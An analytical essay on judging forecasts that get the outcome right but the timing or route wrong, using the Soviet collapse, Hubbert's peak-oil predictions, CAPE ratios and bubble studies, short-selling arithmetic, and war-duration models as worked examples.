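If a common pressure exists, people should be able to observe its effects before the outcome. In the 1970s and 1980s the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet data to show that infant mortality was rising and that adults were dying younger, which Lipset and Bence say was happening in no other country. This was evidence that the system was failing, whether or not China attacked. It was weaker evidence that the state would fall, because a government can survive such failures, as North Korea's did in the 1990s during a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of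 people.

In 1995 Collins reviewed his forecast in a symposium in the American Journal of Sociology. He argued that the right theory and accurate data make such predictions possible, and gave his own as an example. In the same issue, the economist Timur Kuran argued that sudden revolutions will keep surprising people because citizens of a dictatorship hide what they want. Levin had based his forecast on this kind of concealment among officials. He could predict that the concealment would end but not when, because even the officials did not know how many of their colleagues agreed with them.

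In computing, the falling cost of processing power helped rule-based, statistical and neural methods alike. Someone who predicted in 1957 that a computer would become chess champion, because computers would become millions of times faster, would deserve full credit whichever method won. Simon and Newell deserve less credit because they argued mainly from progress in heuristic programming.

Forecasters can avoid much of this dispute by dividing their probability among routes beforehand and leaving some for routes they have not thought of. If Amalrik had given a 60% chance of collapse by 1995, with 40% through war with China and 20% through anything else, his Brier score would have been 0.16 for the outcome and 0.16 for the route through China. Someone who also gave collapse a 60% chance, but only 5% through war with China, would have had the same score for the outcome and a nearly perfect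 one for that route.

### When the route matters

A life insurer can set a price knowing only how likely a customer is to die in a given year, but a doctor who wants to prevent the death has to know the probable cause. Forecasts of the Soviet collapse also differed in whether the people using them needed to know how it would happen. Kennan's policy of containment, for example, did not depend on whether the system would break up or mellow.

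Other preparations did depend on the route. The Soviet breakup left long-range nuclear missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia, and the US Congress hurriedly voted money to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. A government that had prepared for Amalrik's forecast would have concentrated on the Chinese border. One that had read Collins in 1986 could have worked out which new countries would inherit missiles, even though his date was much too late.

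The route matters to investors too. Someone who correctly expects a country's oil output to rise can still lose money by buying conventional fields if the new oil comes from shale. In 1954 a company that expected machine translation would probably have hired linguists to write grammar rules, but it would have done better in the long run to keep every document it translated with its original.

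## Hubbert's forecasts of peak oil

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told an oil industry meeting in San Antonio that American crude oil production would peak within about 10 to 15 years and then decline until the oil was gone. Production peaked in 1970, and Hubbert became famous. *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* counts 1,400 publications that cite his paper. But the decline stopped in 2008, and the United States now produces more crude oil than any country ever has. Hubbert's forecast is a good test of how strongly a correct date supports the rest of a forecast.

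### Counting rectangles

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) treated oil as a fixed supply, since almost no new oil forms in a few thousand years. Yearly production from a fixed supply has to start at zero, pass through one or more peaks and return to zero. The area under the curve of yearly production is the total amount of oil ever produced, so anyone who knows that total can rule out every curve with a different area.

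Hubbert adjusted other geologists' estimates to get a US total of 150 billion barrels. Each rectangle on the graph's grid represented 25 billion barrels, so the area under the production curve had to equal six rectangles. Production had already filled slightly more than two and was still rising, and the curve also needed room for a long decline, because old fields run down slowly. Hubbert thought it almost impossible to draw the rest without a peak in about 1965. When he supposed that the total was 50 billion barrels higher, equal to eight more fields the size of the giant one in East Texas, the peak moved only to about 1970.

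Hubbert later described such curves with the logistic equation. In the form that Oil & Gas Journal's *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* finds in his 1982 paper, yearly production is

kQ(1 − Q/U),

where Q is the oil produced so far and U is the total ever recoverable. While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows at a rate of about k a year. As Q rises, the bracket shrinks. Production peaks when half of U is gone, at a rate of kU/4, and the wait until then is

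(1/k) × ln((U − Q)/Q).

By January 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels. Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives k as 6% for both of Hubbert's curves, which makes the wait 10.3 years if U is 150 billion and 17.2 years if it is 200 billion. But 6% can't be right for the lower total. Production would then peak at 0.06 × 150/4, or 2.25 billion barrels a year, and the country had already produced 2.42 billion in 1955. The table also shows the values of k that match the 1955 figure:

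| Total ever recoverable (billion barrels) | k | Wait from January 1956 | Peak year in the model | Peak output (billion barrels a year) | Hubbert's own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6% | 10.3 years | 1966 | 2.25 | About 1965 |
| 150 | 7.1% | 8.7 years | 1964 | 2.7 | About 1965 |
| 200 | 6% | 17.2 years | 1973 | 3.0 | About 1970 |
| 200 | 6.25% | 16.5 years | 1972 | 3.1 | About 1970 |

The equation gives dates close to those Hubbert had found by drawing. In 1962 he instead fitted the curve to past production. *Hubbert's model*, an article by A. J. Cavallo in Oil & Gas Journal, reports the result as a total of 170 billion barrels and a growth rate of 0.687. The decimal point must be a misprint, because that rate would put the peak in 1916, while a rate of 0.0687 puts it in 1966.

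A third more oil delays the peak by only five to eight years because half of the extra oil comes out after the peak, and the other half, 25 billion barrels, doesn't last long in a country that produces about 3 billion a year. The delay stays modest even for much larger totals because it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists rival estimates from the following years. The highest, which it infers from a 1962 letter by Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, is 1,000 billion barrels, nearly seven times Hubbert's main estimate. With k at 6%, that much oil would have delayed the peak by 38 years, to 2004.

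### The American record

US production peaked in 1970 at about 3.5 billion barrels. Hubbert's main estimate gave a peak in 1965, a signed error of +5 years. His 1970 date assumed the higher total, which he included in case his own estimate was too low, but admirers usually credit him with that date. Under Mullins's 30% rule, a five-year error on a nine-year forecast is a failure, but the 1970 forecast would have passed.

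Hubbert also underestimated how much oil the United States would produce at its peak. According to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*, he expected around 3 billion barrels a year, about 15% less than the country produced in 1970.

His forecast that output would then decline seemed right for almost four decades. Alaskan oil interrupted the decline for a few years, but by 2008 output had fallen by nearly half. Then companies began to produce shale oil on a large scale. They drill sideways through a layer of dense rock, then use hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which means pumping in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock and let the oil flow out.

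In early February 2018, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that US crude oil output had averaged 10.038 million barrels a day the previous November. EIA's *U.S. monthly crude oil production exceeds 10 million barrels per day* (2018) noted that this was just short of the monthly record of 10.044 million, set in November 1970. Four weeks later the agency revised the figure to 10.057 million, and Reuters' *U.S. crude oil production hit all-time record in November* (2018) reported that output had broken the 47-year-old record.

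Output has since risen much further. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) gives 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025 and forecasts 13.8 million for 2026. *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* (Blum, 2026) puts output above 14 million by November. The EIA's annual figures for 2020–2025 add up to 27 billion barrels, so the United States produced more than half as much oil in those six years as it had from 1859 to 1955. Its total since 1859 is now well over 200 billion barrels, more than Hubbert's higher estimate of all the oil it would ever produce.

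Natural gas followed a similar course. Hubbert expected US gas production to peak in about 1970 at 14 trillion cubic feet a year. It peaked in 1973 at more than 21 trillion and then declined, but fracking raised it past that record about four decades later.

### The world peak

Hubbert estimated that the world would produce 1,250 billion barrels of oil in total. He expected world output to peak in about 2000 at two and a half times the mid-1950s rate, or very roughly 35 million barrels a day. According to EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026), Russia produced about 9.9 million barrels a day in 2025 and Saudi Arabia 9.6 million. Together with the United States, they produced about 33 million barrels a day.

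| Crude oil, in million barrels a day | Hubbert's forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1970 | About 8 | 9.6 |
| United States, 2025 | About 1 (logistic curve, higher total) | 13.7 |
| World, around 2000 | Roughly 35, the peak | About 68 |

World oil output did not peak in 2000 and was still setting records in 2025, so the signed date error is at least +25 years. Hubbert's total of 1,250 billion barrels was also too low, because the world has already produced more than that.

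In 2026 world oil output fell sharply because a war with Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that the supply of all oil liquids, a broader category than crude oil, was 105.4 million barrels a day in October. That was 2.9 million less than a year earlier, after an average shortfall of 8 million from March to September. This fall is no evidence for Hubbert's theory, because it was caused by war rather than depletion. But 2025 could turn out to be the peak year if production never fully recovers.

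### Price, technology and a growing total

The logistic equation has no term for the price of oil, although price helps determine how much oil is worth extracting. In a March 2026 survey that the EIA cites, oil executives said that drilling in the Permian Basin, the largest American shale region, covered its costs at an oil price of $63 a barrel in one of the basin's two main parts and $69 in the other. American oil averaged $65 in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026. At $50, much of the Permian's oil would not be worth drilling for, and a careful forecaster would leave it out of U.

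Technology also changes U. Hubbert knew this, and pointed out that producers were recovering only about a third of the oil underground. He expected better methods to make the decline gentler but not to significantly affect the date of the peak within 10 or 15 years. This was reasonable for 15 years ahead, but he did not foresee that better methods would eventually end the decline.

Hubbert's own paper showed that a region's production can peak more than once. Drillers in Illinois found most of the oil they could locate from surface rocks between 1905 and about 1910, and production then declined for 25 years. In 1937 they started using seismographs to look deeper, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak, much higher than the first. Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* explains that a simple Hubbert curve suits a region with many fields and a single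 cycle of discovery. The contiguous United States seemed to be such a region, since discoveries had peaked in the late 1930s and production in about 1970. Fracking then began another cycle there, much as seismographs had in Illinois.

Each recoverable barrel added to U delays the halfway point by half a barrel of production. If U grows by two barrels for each barrel produced, the halfway point never gets any closer. Whether a peak is near then depends on how fast engineers and prices add to U, which can't be inferred from past production.

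*An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources* (Sterman and Richardson, 1983) tested Hubbert's method on a computer simulation of the world's oil. The method could accurately estimate the total amount of oil 20 years before the peak, while the Geological Survey's method, which reasons by analogy from explored regions to unexplored ones, overestimated it. This is good evidence that Hubbert's method can work when the simulated world resembles the real one, but a simulation written in 1983 could not show whether something like fracking would be developed.

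Some oil specialists think the method was never suited to real forecasting. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, a reply to Cavallo, recommends the bell curve only for introducing students to the subject.

### Did Hubbert mean only conventional oil?

Hubbert's defenders say that his forecast was about conventional oil, which comes out of a well without fracking or mining. His 1956 paper gives them some support, since its reserve figures cover oil "capable of being extracted by present techniques" and it counts oil shales and tar sands separately. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) divides American output into fracked and other oil, and finds that the other oil kept declining after 2008. Total output closely followed a bell curve until 2008, but that curve was fitted to the data up to that year, so the match is not evidence that Hubbert's forecast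 succeeded.

Today's shale oil is liquid crude that fracking releases from dense rock. It does not come from the oil shales that Hubbert set aside, which contain a solid that turns into oil only when heated. The EIA counts shale oil as crude oil, which is what Hubbert forecast. He also discussed what better techniques would do, so it's hard to argue that his forecast applied only if nobody invented them.

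Defenders can excuse any failed forecast of scarcity by calling each new source unconventional. Forecasts that gave separate figures for conventional crude and all liquids in advance allow a fairer test. According to *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (2016), Jean Laherrère, who used Hubbert's curves, expected conventional crude to peak at about 73 million barrels a day around 2015–2018, and all liquids to peak at about 94 million around 2020. He was wrong about all liquids, as supply was about 108 million barrels a day in October 2025. His forecast for conventional crude may have been much closer, but it is hard to score because agencies define the categories differently.

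The defence also doesn't address why the forecast mattered. Hubbert warned of a growing gap between the oil Americans wanted and the oil they could produce at home. Fracked oil meets the same demand as other oil, and it eventually narrowed that gap.

### What the peak in 1970 could show

For years the Geological Survey's McKelvey had argued that the country had far more oil than Hubbert thought, and the peak of 1970 seemed to settle the dispute. With k at 6%, a peak in the middle of 1970 implies a total of about 180 billion barrels. A peak five years earlier would have implied about 145 billion, and one five years later about 220 billion. The date was therefore evidence against totals of 600 billion or more, provided one bell curve described all of the country's oil.

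The date of the peak could not test that assumption, because two different theories implied a peak in about 1970. One was that the United States was running out of oil, and the other was that it was running out of oil that drillers could reach with the methods of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1969 should still have thought so in 1971. The theories differed only about what would happen if drillers found a way to reach the rest of the oil.

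Later evidence seemed to support the first theory. Oil prices rose enormously between 1973 and 1980, and companies drilled far more wells, but by 1990 output had still not returned to its 1970 level, so there were good reasons to conclude that the decline was permanent. High prices were not enough to reverse it without a cheap way to crack dense rock, and companies did not use one widely until almost two decades later.

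Hubbert got the date right because he could derive it from the second theory alone, but his forecast of a permanent decline also required the first. Forecasters who get a date right deserve credit for the reasoning that the date depended on, and in this case that reasoning was little help in predicting the country's oil production in 2025.

### From a peak in supply to a peak in demand

Forecasters now mostly expect oil production to peak because demand will fall, mainly as a result of electric cars. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, predicted in 2023 that demand would peak before 2030. The Edge Singapore reported that the agency expected consumption of up to 102 million barrels a day by the late 2020s, followed by an "undulating plateau lasting for many years".

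Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the IEA's projections of a peak in demand "nonsensical", according to Inspectioneering's *IEA world oil and gas demand could grow until 2050* (2025). Carbon Brief's *IEA* reported that the agency brought back a scenario based only on policies already in force in 2025, after pressure from the Trump administration. In that scenario, demand keeps growing until 2050.

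The agency's outlook of November 2026 kept its main scenarios much the same despite the war, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. It also added a case in which governments respond to the war by moving away from imported fuel faster, which The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* describes. The figures below count oil more narrowly than the monthly supply figures do, so they are not directly comparable:

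| IEA scenario | What governments do | World oil demand, in million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies (2025 outlook) | Keep only the policies already in force | No peak; 113 in 2050 |
| Stated policies (2026 outlook) | Also carry out plans they have firmly developed | Peak by 2030; just over 101 in 2035 |
| Additional response (2026 outlook) | Speed up electrification and efficiency because of the war | 97 in 2035; 85 in 2050 |

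By 2050 the highest and lowest of the IEA's scenarios differ by 28 million barrels a day, about twice what the United States now produces. The IEA does not attach probabilities to them, so nobody can score them as forecasts. They show how much the peak depends on government decisions, which Hubbert's equation leaves out.

The year of a demand peak may be especially hard to predict because the expected curve is so flat that a recession or a war could easily determine which year is highest. In the stated policies scenario, demand falls by only about a million barrels a day between its peak and 2035. According to Xinhua, the war cut demand in the second quarter of 2026 by about 5 million barrels a day compared with a year earlier.

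Demand for a fuel can peak while plenty of it is left. Hubbert's 1956 paper also included a curve for American coal output that peaked in about 2150, at around four times the level when he wrote. Output has instead fallen by more than half since 2008, even though most of the coal is still in the ground. Power companies caused most of the drop by switching to cheap gas from fracking and then to wind and solar power.

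If world oil production peaks around 2030 for similar reasons, Hubbert's forecast that it would peak will have come true about 30 years late. People feared the peak because they expected shortages and rising prices afterward, but falling demand tends to push prices down. An oil exporter who left oil underground in 2000, hoping to sell it for more after the peak, could be right about the peak and still struggle to find buyers.

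## Predicting stock market returns and crashes without their dates

Investors, like oil exporters, can be right about an event and still lose money because it comes too late. Many have said that share prices were too high and would eventually fall. Critics reply that such a forecast is worth little without a date, because investors have to choose when to act on it. This dispute is easier to test than similar ones about wars or inventions because share price records cover more than a century.

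### Prices and ten years of earnings

The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, is a common measure of whether shares are expensive. It divides the price of a share index by its companies' average yearly earnings, after inflation, over the past ten years. If the index stands at 3,000 and those earnings averaged 100, the ratio is 30. The average matters because earnings can collapse in a recession, and dividing by a single bad year's earnings would make shares look expensive just when they may be cheap.

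Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends*, compared price-to-earnings ratios with later returns on American shares between 1871 and 1987. High prices relative to earnings tended to precede low returns, especially over long periods. The ratio based on ten years of earnings explained 4% of the variation in returns over the next year, 11% over three years and 40% over ten.

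The difference arises partly because drift adds up faster than noise. Suppose an expensive market lowers the expected return by 3 percentage points a year, while actual returns typically vary by 18 points from year to year. Over one year, the effect is a sixth of the noise. Over ten years, the effect adds up to 30 points, while the noise grows only to 18 × √10, or about 57 points, so the effect is more than half the noise.

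A forecast that explains 40% of the variation reduces the typical error by only 23%, since √(1 − 0.4) is about 0.77. If ten-year returns typically differ from their average by 5 percentage points a year, forecasts from the ratio would typically be wrong by almost 4 points.

The value of a correct forecast also depends on how long it takes to come true. Suppose the ratio is 30 and an investor rightly predicts that it will fall to 20. Earnings grow by 2% a year after inflation, and dividends add another 2%:

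| Time the ratio takes to fall from 30 to 20 | Yearly return on shares until then, after inflation |
|---|---|
| 2 years | −15% |
| 5 years | −4% |
| 10 years | 0% |
| 20 years | +2% |
| It never falls | +4% |

If safe bonds pay 1% after inflation, the investor gains by switching to them if the fall takes ten years but loses if it takes twenty. The break-even point is about 14 years. If the fall takes longer than that, the investor does better by ignoring the forecast, even though it is correct.

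### How many decades are there?

A ten-year forecast takes ten years to check, so the data from 1871 to 1987 contain only 11 separate tests. Researchers usually get more by starting a new ten-year period every year or every month. But periods that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, and the ratio hardly changes from one year to the next. Fifty years of monthly data contain hundreds of overlapping ten-year periods, but these provide only about as much information as seven separate ones.

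Shiller acknowledged the problem in his slides *Are Stocks Too High?* (2018), citing the economists Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson. Common statistical corrections for overlap can make the evidence look about twice as strong as it is. In simulations of a market where nothing predicts returns, a link as strong as the observed one appears about 10% of the time. The link is therefore probably real, but the data alone can't rule out chance.

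Ma, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *CAPE Ratios and Long-Term Returns*, argue that ten-year returns are considerably more predictable than people thought. They point out that the usual CAPE ratio compares the price of the companies in the index today with the earnings of whichever companies were in the index in each of the past ten years. They instead calculate a ratio for each of today's companies from its own past earnings, then average these ratios, weighted by market value.

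They tested both versions out of sample, forecasting returns that they had not used to fit the forecasting equation. According to Alpha Architect, an investment research site, the corrected ratio reduced the average squared error by 58% compared with always predicting the historical average return, while the usual ratio reduced it by 47%. These figures correspond to reductions of about 35% and 27% in the typical error.

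The improvement was larger in recent decades, which is a good answer to critics who thought the ratio had stopped working. It does much less to address the shortage of data. The predictions cover 1974 to 2024 (LeCompte, 2026, *CAPE Ratio (P/E10) Based on Index Component CAPEs*), so they contain only five separate decades, and Ma and colleagues designed their correction after those decades were over.

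### Trading on the ratio

A statistical link is useful to investors only if they can make money from it. In *Market Timing*, Asness, Ilmanen and Maloney, of the investment firm AQR, tested a strategy that held more shares when they were cheap by past standards and fewer when they were expensive. Over 115 years it did better than simply holding shares, but in the second half of that period it did worse. They describe its out-of-sample performance as "directionally right but weak and disappointing".

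The strategy fell behind largely because shares were more expensive, relative to earnings, in the later half than in the earlier one. An investor who compared the price-earnings ratio with its past values kept concluding that shares were overpriced, and so held too few of them while they rose.

Asness, Ilmanen and Maloney suggest adding "a dose of momentum", which means also considering whether prices have recently been rising or falling. An investor can then keep expensive shares while they rise and sell once they start to fall. Recent price movement provides some of the information about timing that the ratio lacks.

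A forecast of unusually low returns can be right without being a reason to sell, because expensive shares can be a better investment than the alternatives. Quantpedia's *An Interesting Analysis of Shiller’s CAPE Ratio* describes a study by Dimitrov and Jain of periods when the ratio was in its ninth decile, higher than about 80% of its other values. Even then, shares returned more on average over the next ten years than safe government debt.

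### Forty industries that doubled

A crash is a more definite event than a decade of low returns, but Fama doubts that anyone can identify one in advance, and he has complained about the credit people get for calling bubbles. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He later said that anyone who claims to have found a bubble must be able to predict "that there is some end to it".

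Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on American industries since 1928. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled within two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and counted a crash if the industry's shares then fell by 40% or more from a peak within the next two years. Because of this deadline, a bubble call made in 1996 would not be counted as correct for a crash that began in 2000.

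| What happened in the next two years | Industries | Average return after one year | Average return after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| No crash | 19 | +21% | +46% |
| All | 40 | +7% | 0% |

About 53% of the industries crashed, compared with a base rate of 14% for any industry in any two-year period. The crash rate was higher after bigger rises, at 80% for the 15 industries that had risen by 150% on the same two measures.

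Fama was still right about average returns. Gains in the industries that kept rising almost exactly offset losses in those that crashed, so someone who bet against all 40 for two years would have roughly broken even before costs. Health shares, which doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, kept rising by more than 65% a year for the next three years. These results support a forecast that a crash is unusually likely, but not that the average investor will lose money.

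The crashes were also hard to date. In the 21 industries that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after the industry had qualified. In nine of them, the crash began within three months, and shares lost an average of 41% in the first year. In the other 12, shares gained an average of 22% in the first year. Most crashes left little time to sell, because shares lost at least 20% in a single month in 17 of the 21 industries.

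Several of the 40 cases came from the same boom, so they amount to fewer than 40 independent cases. Computer software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment all qualified in the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 107 price rises in 31 other countries, and 53 of these (50%) ended in a crash, compared with a base rate of 24%. The time between qualifying and peaking varied widely. Technology shares qualified 23 months before their peak in Germany but at the peak in Switzerland.

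Some other signs helped to separate the rises that crashed from those that continued. In the rises that crashed, prices had usually sped up and become more volatile, more companies had issued new shares, and the newest companies' shares had risen most. In the American cases, heavy trading and fast-growing sales did not help, because they were common in both groups. An investor who used the helpful signs could have beaten the market over two years or more, but doing so over one year was virtually impossible. Even the two-year result overstates what an investor could have done, because an investor in 1928 would not have known which signs would work.

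### A short sale that was right and lost money

People who expect a share to fall can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later to return it. Suppose someone sells a share short at 100. Its price climbs to 130, as in the average case above, and then falls 40% to 78. A seller who holds on until the price reaches 78 makes 22. But at the peak the seller has lost 30, and anyone without enough capital to cover that loss has to buy the share back at 130 and misses the later profit.

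Brokers usually intervene before the money runs out. Suppose the seller starts with 50 of their own, and the broker requires the remaining amount to be at least 30% of the share's current price, a typical rule in the United States:

| Share price | Seller's profit or loss | Seller's own money left | Minimum the broker requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 115 | −15 | 35 | 34.5 |
| 130 | −30 | 20 | 39 |
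| 78 | +22 | 72 | 23.4 |

When the price rises just above 115, the seller has to add money or accept a loss of about 15. They would have needed to start with 69 to reach the last row without adding money. Two sellers with the same correct forecast can therefore get opposite results because one has more capital.

A seller who correctly predicts a crash can still end up worse off, however much capital they have, if prices rise far enough first. Precious metal shares in the late 1970s rose another 107% before they peaked. A share sold at 100 would have reached 207, and a 40% fall would have brought it down only to 124. A 40% crash leaves the price above the seller's sale price after any further rise of more than 67%.

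A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, and the buyer can lose only what the option cost. But options expire, so the buyer is betting on when the price will fall as well as whether it will, and has to pay again for each new option.

### Why traders wait

Share prices may not fall quickly even when many professionals know they are too high. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why in 1997. Most professionals trade with other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. Suppose a fund bets against overpriced shares and loses 20% of its money as they rise further. The bet now looks better, because the shares are even more overpriced, but some clients see the loss and withdraw their money. To pay them, the manager has to close part of the bet by buying back shares, which pushes the price up again.

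Something like this happened to Julian Robertson, whose hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, largely refused to buy internet shares in the late 1990s. Clients withdrew billions of dollars, and in March 2000, about three weeks after the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked, Robertson announced that the firm would close. Tiger had also lost heavily on other bets, including one on the Japanese yen, so its view of internet shares was not the only reason it closed.

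Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier described another reason in 2003, which applies even to traders with plenty of their own money. In their model, traders discover one after another that shares are overpriced, but none of them knows whether they were among the first or the last to find out. The price collapses only when enough of them sell. A trader who sells alone gives up further gains without ending the boom, so each one waits and tries to sell just before the others.

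It can be sensible to keep holding a share even when a crash is likely. Suppose the share rises 3% in any month without a crash and loses 40% in a crash. If the chance of a crash is 5% a month, the expected gain from holding it for another month is 0.95 × 3% − 0.05 × 40%, or about 0.9%. If the chance is 8%, the expected loss is about 0.4%.

Over two years, these monthly chances give a 71% and an 86% chance of a crash. A trader who knows only that a crash is "very likely within two years" can't tell whether to hold or sell. The decision depends on the chance of a crash in the next month, which is a forecast about the date.

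### Warnings in 1996 and 2026

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. His question had no deadline and was not quite a forecast. Shiller and John Campbell, who had briefed the Fed two days earlier, were more specific and said that ratios like the CAPE pointed to returns close to zero, after inflation, over the next ten years.

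Shares actually returned nearly 6% a year after inflation over that decade. American share prices doubled by March 2000 and then crashed. Greenwood and colleagues noted that even at the low after the crash, prices were higher than when Shiller gave the warning. The same forecast made at the start of 2000 would have been too optimistic, since shares then lost about 3% a year after inflation for ten years. The ratio was far higher by then, so it did give a stronger warning before the worse decade.

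For a few months around the market's low in late 2002, an investor who had sold shares in December 1996 and bought Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) was ahead of one who had kept the shares. By then, shares had returned about 14%, including dividends, and the bills nearly 30%. The advantage was gone by the end of 2003, so an investor could benefit from the warning only by also buying the shares back at the right time.

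Thirty years after Greenspan's speech, the Bank of England was warning about AI. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, spoke of possible market shocks. In late November the Bank said that the scale and breadth of AI financing had made the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, over twice as much as the year before.

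EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Bailey named late profits as one of the dangers of AI investment, along with overvalued returns and a loss of public trust. Late profits matter because borrowers have to repay bonds on fixed dates. A company that borrows to build data centres could fail because its profits arrive three years late, even if AI eventually becomes as valuable as its investors expected.

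Anyone who wants a warning about AI shares that could be proved wrong could copy the test of the 40 industries and ask for the probability of a 40% fall before December 2028. The 53% crash rate would be a reasonable starting point only if AI shares had doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points. The rate was 20% for industries that had risen by only 50% and beaten the market by 50 points.

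A central bank can use an undated warning more easily than a short seller can, because it can pay for protection a little at a time. Suppose making banks hold more capital costs the economy 1 unit a year and would prevent a loss of 30 units in a crash. The requirement is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above about 3% a year, whenever the crash comes. The central bank still needs a rough yearly probability, but unlike the short seller, it doesn't have to know whether the chance of a crash in the coming month is 5% or 8%.

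## Forecasting who wins a war and how long it lasts

A government with the stronger army can still lose a war if its money or its public's patience runs out before it wins, just as a short seller who correctly predicts a crash can go broke before it happens. The evidence for the common assumption that a war's winner is easier to forecast than its length is weaker than it looks.

### How well models predict length

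In *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, Bennett and Stam (1996) statistically modelled the chance that an ongoing war will end in a given period, using 78 wars and up to 17 variables. They found that wars of manoeuvre, in which an army tries to break through quickly, tend to be short. Wars of attrition last longer, and campaigns that mainly try to make the enemy suffer, such as guerrilla wars, last longer still. Rough terrain and evenly matched forces also lengthen wars. Surprise attacks made little difference on average, and the type of government mattered less than military factors.

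According to *Predictions of War Duration* (2025), the model's forecasts were wrong by an average factor of about 3.3. For a war that lasted a year, that would mean a forecast of less than four months or more than three years. The figure is only a rough guide, because Bennett and Stam later found errors in the accuracy they had reported. They corrected these in *Revisiting predictions of war duration* and still found that the model did significantly better than a naive one.

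*Predictions of War Duration* argues that every such model will fail, because the lengths of wars from 1480 to 1941 look as random as the decay of radioactive atoms. This doesn't follow. Ages at death also form a smooth curve, but doctors can still tell that some patients will probably die sooner than others. The paper's formula also differs from radioactive decay, because it implies that a war becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. It implies too that half of wars last more than three years, although the paper gives a half-life of 1.25 years.

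Other researchers have found that wars become less likely to end as they go on. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) estimates that a war has a 57% chance of ending in each of its early years, but only a 9% chance in each later year. A war that reaches this later stage has an even chance of lasting another seven years. Bennett and Stam found no such decline once they allowed for strategy, terrain and the other variables.

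Both findings can be right. Suppose half of wars have a 60% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance that a new war ends in its first year is then 35%. After three years, 92% of the wars still going are ones with a 10% chance, so the average has dropped to 14%, even though the chance has not changed for any particular war.

### Is the winner easier to forecast?

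The political scientist Patricia Sullivan built a model to predict whether powerful states achieve their aims against weaker opponents, and it was right about roughly 80% of conflicts since 1945. Slashdot's *Can Statistics Predict the Outcome of a War?* reports that it gave the United States a 93% chance of winning the 1991 Gulf War and the Soviet Union a 7% chance of winning in Afghanistan. Sullivan already knew how these wars had ended, which makes the test easier than real forecasting.

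The 80% figure and the average error of a factor of 3.3 measure different things, so a yes-or-no question about length gives a fairer comparison. freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026) analyses wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, using the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars. They lasted from four to 3,734 days, with a median of 139. About 87% ended within 1,141 days, or just over three years, so someone who always predicted that a war would end within that time would have been right more often than Sullivan's model was about winners.

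That rule requires no knowledge of any particular war, so the model of winners should also be compared with a simple rule, the obvious one being that the stronger side wins. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, another political scientist, examined conflicts since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The stronger side won about seven in ten, but fewer than half of those since 1950. Stephen Biddle found that comparing opponents' populations, economies and armies predicted the winner little better than a coin toss.

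The exact length of a war is harder to forecast than who will win, and would be even if forecasters knew equally much about both, because there are many possible lengths and only a few possible results. The studies don't show that forecasters know more about who will win a war than about how long it will last.

### Why a stronger side can't simply end a war

Many political scientists think of war as a form of bargaining. Both sides suffer losses by fighting, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to continuing. Suppose states A and B are fighting over land worth 100 units, the winner will take all of it, and each will suffer losses worth 10 units if they fight on. If A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it expects to gain 60 − 10 = 50 by fighting, and will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. If B agrees about the odds, it will give up as much as 70 to avoid the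 fight.

| A's estimate of its chance of winning | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will give up | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50 | 70 | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 80 | 100 | Yes |
| 80% | 50% | 70 | 60 | No |
| 95% | 70% | 85 | 80 | No |

In the last row, both governments believe that A will probably win, but they still can't agree on terms. The war goes on until their estimates differ by no more than 20 percentage points, the combined cost of fighting. To forecast when the war will end, a forecaster therefore has to predict both who will win the battles and what each government will conclude from them.

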